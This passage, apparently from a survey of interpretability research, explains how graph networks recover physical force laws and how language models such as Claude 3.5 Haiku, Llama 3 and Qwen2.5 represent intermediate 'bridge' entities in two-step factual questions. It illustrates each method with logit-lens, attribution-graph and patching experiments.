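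The same argument implies that the force is a linear function of the message even when the message has 100 numbers, so a probe from the whole message to the force might succeed where the reported test failed. That test resembles a reverse probe, from the force to the message, so low scores may mean only that the messages contain a lot besides force. However, the simulations contained only four or eight bodies, so the networks did not have to be correct for every number of bodies. Unrestricted messages could also encode the other bodies' positions, from which φ could compute the force. An earlier version of the study, *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), did find that its models generalised better to systems with more bodies than in training.

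The researchers then searched for a formula that reproduces the largest message component. The search, called symbolic regression, combines variables and operations at random, keeps the best candidates, and favours formulas that gain a lot of accuracy for little extra complexity. For springs with a natural length of 1, it found approximately

(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r),

where Δx and Δy are the distances along each axis and r is the total distance. This is the correct spring force, measured along a slanted direction. In a controlled comparison on eight simulations, the search recovered the force law in all eight with small messages, in six with the penalty and in none with unrestricted messages.

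This establishes very firmly that the small messages encode the forces, since the formula fits without anyone having supplied the form of the law. The design partly ensures that the network uses the messages, because all information about the other bodies has to pass through them. The designers also built in the order of the steps, so the network did not learn it. The response to a changed message remains untested. Replacing one message with its value for a more distant neighbour should change the acceleration by the difference between the two forces, divided by the mass, but Cranmer and colleagues report no such swap.

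Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the approach to 30 years of data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They recovered Newton's law of gravitation and, after refitting with the formula, nearly perfect relative masses. They also built in more of the answer by having the network give each pair of bodies equal and opposite messages and divide each body's total by a learned number, which serves as its mass. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) credits such results to vector messages being inherently interpretable as forces, combined with a limit on message size. The 2020 comparison suggests that the limit is essential.

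### A formula that outperforms its network

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer: predicting how much more matter than average surrounds a clump of dark matter, from the clump's own properties and those of its neighbours. After training with the penalty, only one of the 100 numbers in each message varied noticeably. The resulting formula for the excess δ around clump i is

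δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dᵢⱼ)^C₇),

where M is mass, dᵢⱼ is the distance between two clumps and the C's are fitted constants. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

There is no known force here to compare the messages with, so the evidence that eᵢ is the network's intermediate quantity is how well the formula fits. In a further experiment, the researchers removed the densest fifth of the clumps from the training data and obtained a formula of the same form. On the remaining clumps, the network's error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the removed clumps, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's was only 0.089. The formula therefore generalizes better than the network, but it no longer describes what the network computes for the densest clumps.

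## Intermediate facts in two-step questions

Given the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model continues with "Austin". A person would probably place Dallas in Texas first and then recall the capital of Texas. It is harder to tell whether a language model takes these two steps than whether a small network computes a slope, because the language model has learned from a huge amount of text and may have memorised the answer.

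### Ways to get from Dallas to Austin

Researchers call Texas the bridge entity, because it is the answer to the first step and the starting point of the second. In the notation used for compositional interpretations, h(Dallas) = Texas and g(Texas, capital) = Austin. The model could also reach Austin in other ways:

- It might have memorised a shortcut, a direct link from Dallas to Austin in questions of this kind.
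- It might work on both steps at once, recalling several state capitals before it has settled on a state and then picking the one that fits.
- It might reach the answer before the bridge, so that Texas appears in the hidden states only as a by-product.

These routes can coexist, and Texas may show up in the hidden states under any of them.

### The logit lens

A quick way to look for the bridge is the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an earlier hidden state **h**. The probability of each possible next token is then

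p = softmax(**E** · LayerNorm(**h**)),

where LayerNorm rescales the state, each row of **E** is the model's output vector for one token, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If "Texas" scores highly halfway through the model, the state encodes Texas in the form that the model uses for writing the word.

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to distinguish the two mechanisms they found in Llama 3. When the model had to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym showed up clearly before the Spanish word did. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never showed up. Most examples clearly fit one mechanism or the other. The intermediate tended to be missing on tasks where a single fixed shift moves the input vectors close to the answer vectors (r² = 0.65), which would make a direct route easy to learn.

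However, failing to detect the bridge entity is only weak evidence that the model took a shortcut. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B knows. The logit lens ranked the right entity among the top ten tokens 78% of the time when the model stated the fact, but at most 0.1% of the time in layers 8 to 26 when the same entity served as a bridge. Shi's interventions, described below, show that the model can still use a bridge at that position.

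### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a more detailed map of how a model got from one prompt to one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build it as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, meaning a transcoder whose features can each contribute to several later layers.
2. Run the prompt with these features in place of the MLPs. Keep the attention patterns from the original run, and add correction terms so that every activation matches the original.
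3. Draw an arrow from each feature to every later feature that it affects directly. The arrow's strength is the first feature's activation times the weight that connects the two.
4. Remove the features and arrows that matter little for the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs 20% of the explained behaviour.

The values on the arrows into a feature add up to its input. For example, if a "Texas" feature contributes 6 to a "say Austin" feature and a "say a capital" feature contributes 4, the total input is 10. A researcher then merges features with similar meanings into groups.

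The graph describes the stand-in, which has the same activations as the original model on this prompt but might respond differently to a change. The graph also doesn't show why attention moved information from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat it as a source of hypotheses, which they test on the original model.

### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such a graph for the Dallas prompt. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The two paths meet at "say Austin". The researchers found shortcut reasoning alongside these paths.

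The researchers grouped and labeled the features before testing the groups on the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected the Texas features. The model therefore represents the state and the request for a capital separately, as the two-step account requires.

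Next, they took the features that represent California in a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". For places that are not US states, they sometimes had to activate the replacement features more strongly.

This is good evidence that the model uses the encoded state, but it comes from one hand-picked example. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also inhibited groups by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which is a larger change than removing them.

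### Does the swap transfer the state or its capital?

"Sacramento" is also the answer to the Oakland prompt. The injected features could in principle have carried the finished answer instead of the state, although Lindsey and colleagues' graph has a separate group for "say Sacramento", which they did not inject. A donor that asks for something else would settle the matter. Suppose the donor prompt is "the largest city in the state containing Oakland is":

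| If the swapped part… | Answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|
| has no effect | Austin |
| carries the donor's finished answer | Los Angeles |
| carries the donor's state | Sacramento |

The problem is more serious when researchers swap an entire hidden state. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies models that reason through a series of hidden states instead of written words. Swapping the state at the start of that series changed the output to the donor's answer in 90.1% of cases. But the model had already read the whole problem by then, so the state could have contained either the bridge or the final answer. Because the base and the donor shared their last input, swapping either one would produce the donor's answer. The result shows that the model uses the state, but not that it uses the state as a bridge.

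A longer chain makes copying less plausible. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a model sees the Canadian flag and has to name the region that contains the country's capital. Changing only components related to the country turned "Ottawa, Ontario" into "Athens, Attica". The method for choosing components excluded the tokens of the final answer. Also changing the components for the capital made such replacements succeed more often, so the country components did not fully control the answer. Replacing the whole hidden state always worked, but that state can carry the country, the capital and the region at once.

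### An intermediate group in 97 of 100 questions

The Dallas result might be a lucky example, and grouping features by hand takes too long to check many others. Patel and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to group features from the model under study, Google's Gemma-2-2B, for 100 questions about capitals. The bridge was a US state in half the questions and a country in the other half. The procedure found a group for the bridge in 97 of the 100 graphs. Of the other three, two contained suitable features that GPT-5 mini had not grouped, and one contained none.

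GPT-5 mini saw the question and the model's most likely answers, so it could have guessed which state to look for. Its instructions were to base group names only on the descriptions of their features, which reduces but doesn't remove this risk. An intervention provides independent evidence. Setting the bridge group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the group's activation raised it, whether or not the model had initially been right.

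The result is therefore evidence that the model both encodes and uses the bridge across many questions. It doesn't separate the bridge from the answer, because suppressing or amplifying features that only promote "Austin" would have the same effect. Patel and colleagues did not replace one state with another.

The same procedure also shows that a group can look sensible without capturing the mechanism. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that described a step of arithmetic. Most were named for digits or other symbols in the problem, yet these groups still scored well on automated tests of whether their members belong together.

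Arora and colleagues found much the same Dallas circuit in the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They picked 23 neurons with informative descriptions from 257 influential ones, and the 23 fell into six groups. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Varying a single "say a capital" neuron could also change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tested. The state's name is evidently available to the model, and this neuron helps turn it into a capital.

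Attention has to move the bridge to where the second step takes place. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) identifies attention heads that encode the bridge and replaces their output with its average. This raises the loss on two-step questions by 0.84 to 2.07, which corresponds to cutting the probability of the right answer by a factor of 2.3 to 8. Like any ablation, this shows that the heads matter, but not that they would pass on a different bridge correctly.

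### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Models often fail on two-step questions even when they can answer each step. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that Llama 3 3B failed on 20 to 100% of the questions for which it got both steps right, depending on the task. Averaged over four tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the reason in an eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. Each fact links one entity to another by a relation, as "capital" links Texas to Austin. The network learned every fact individually, but its two-step training questions used only 95% of them (the practised facts) and left out the other 5% (the isolated facts). The test questions were all new combinations.

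| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% |
| Practised | Isolated | almost 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0% |

The logit lens located the bridge at layer 5, at the token for the first relation. From layer 6, the probability of the answer rose at the token for the second relation. In this kind of transformer, the state at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the state at the first relation can't depend on the second or hold the answer to the particular question. The Dallas prompt doesn't rule this out, because "capital" comes before "Dallas".

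Zhang and colleagues then replaced the bridge's state with the same entity's state from an unrelated single fact. They also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer, so that no trace of the right answer could cause a success. The replacement usually failed early in training. It succeeded more often as training continued, while accuracy on new two-step questions also rose. Replacing the bridge's state with random noise lowered accuracy. These results show that the network uses the bridge, that states for the same bridge entity are interchangeable, and that the network isn't copying an answer.

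The failures with isolated second facts occur because the network looks those facts up in its lower layers. Suppose it has learned "the capital of Texas is Austin" only as an isolated fact. When "Texas" is in the text, the lower layers look up Austin and the upper layers just convert the result into an output. In a two-step question, Texas first appears at layer 5, above the layers that can look up its capital.

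Two results support this account. For single facts, a linear map from the hidden state at layer 5 predicted the final hidden state almost perfectly, so little was left to look up after that layer. Blocking attention from the relation to the entity in layers 6 to 8 also hardly affected single facts, but blocking the corresponding attention to the bridge reduced two-step accuracy to nearly zero.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues ran the same four layers twice, so that the second pass could reuse the lookups of the first. This raised accuracy to 97% when only the second fact was isolated and to 84% when both were. The original network can answer every second step when asked it separately, but "find the bridge, then look up the answer" describes how it handles two-step questions well only when the second fact is practised.

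Ordinary training on text may provide little of this practice. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that most models scored close to chance on two-step questions about birth years. Only the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, began to do better than chance, and this advantage mostly vanished when 500 tokens of background text were added.

### Repairing the bridge alone

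Shi further trained existing language models on new facts, for example that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could then repeat the new facts 97 to 100% of the time, but when asked for the head of state of the person's country, they were right only about 30% of the time. They answered the same kind of question correctly 51 to 54% of the time when it relied on facts they already knew.

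To find the fault, Shi ran the original model on the neutral sentence "This is about Japan" and saved its hidden state at the word "Japan". Shi then inserted this state into the two-step question, replacing only the state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 21–28%, depending on how the model had learned the fact, to 54–55%. It reached 35–45% in Llama-3-8B and 45–51% in Qwen3-8B. Inserting the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20%.

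This result separates use of the bridge from copying more clearly than the other language-model results here. The donor sentence doesn't mention a head of state, so the model has to combine the inserted country with the request in the question, as in the networks built to recombine a message with their own memory. Shi also ran the test in reverse, on models trained so that the bridge already had the right form. Putting the old country back lowered their accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

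The form of the bridge mattered as much as its content. Shi trained models to make the bridge resemble different targets. Accuracy on the three models was 62 to 71% when the target was the model's state on reading the entity's name, but only 22 or 23% when it was the output vector that makes the model write the name. The logit lens looks for entities in the form the model uses to write them, which helps explain why it can miss a working bridge.

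Shi concludes that the second step is intact and only the bridge is wrong, while Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the second step. The two findings are compatible. Shi's models had a new first fact and a familiar second one, which corresponds to Zhang and colleagues' case of an isolated first fact and a practised second one, where the network also succeeded once the bridge had the same form as elsewhere. Neither study shows that a consistent bridge is always enough, and between 45 and 65% of Shi's repaired questions still failed, depending on the model and how it had learned the fact.

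### When the answer appears before the bridge

The view that models work through the steps of a question in order comes mostly from two-step questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. They used only questions for which the model answered both the whole question and every step correctly.

They read the hidden states with Patchscopes, which copies a state into a placeholder in another prompt. That prompt contains short descriptions of known entities, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and the model continues it by describing whatever the copied state represents. The table gives the average earliest layer at which this method recovered each entity in Llama 3.

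| Steps in the question | First bridge, at the end of the subject's name | Final answer, at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

In four-step questions, the final answer appeared before the first bridge. Since each layer of a transformer depends only on the layers below it, an answer present at layer 4 can't have come from a bridge that first forms at layer 5. Liu and colleagues conclude that models do not strictly go through the steps in order. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including likely answers, and that attention in later layers extracts the right one.

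The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the earliest layer where Patchscopes detects an entity may not be the layer where the entity forms. The early answer may also be a guess from the question's wording, which the model later confirms step by step. To test whether the early signal matters, Liu and colleagues replaced activations with those from a run where they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing activations at the subject, but in Llama 3 it had a much smaller effect than replacing those at the subject. The early signal therefore seems to influence answers more in GPT-J, the weaker model.

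An early answer can be a sign of memorisation. While Zhang and colleagues' network was still memorising its training questions, the answer became visible before the bridge was clearly formed. Once the network could answer new combinations, the bridge came first. Liu and colleagues did not find the answer appearing before the bridge in two-step questions, so their result does not contradict the two-step account of the Dallas example.

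### What a shortcut does to the interpretation

A compositional interpretation requires that changing the bridge changes the answer accordingly, and that Dallas has no other route to the answer. The shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku violates the second requirement, even though the swap produced the predicted answer. The interpretation does not require a readout to detect the bridge before anything else.

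A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose the two-step route adds 5 to the score of the capital of whichever state the model represents, and the shortcut adds 2 to Austin's score. On the normal prompt, Austin scores 7. After a swap to California, Sacramento scores 5 and Austin 2, so the model answers "Sacramento" and the shortcut goes unnoticed. If the shortcut added 6 instead, Austin would win 6 to 5 and the swap would appear to fail, even though the two-step route hadn't changed.

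Researchers should therefore report the scores of both answers, not only which is higher. They can also measure the shortcut by changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt while holding the state's representation at Texas. If the model has no shortcut, its score for Austin will not change. In the example with the weaker shortcut, that score would fall from 7 to 5, and a matching shortcut from Oakland would give Sacramento a score of 2. "Find the state, then its capital" would describe most of the computation, with an error of known size.
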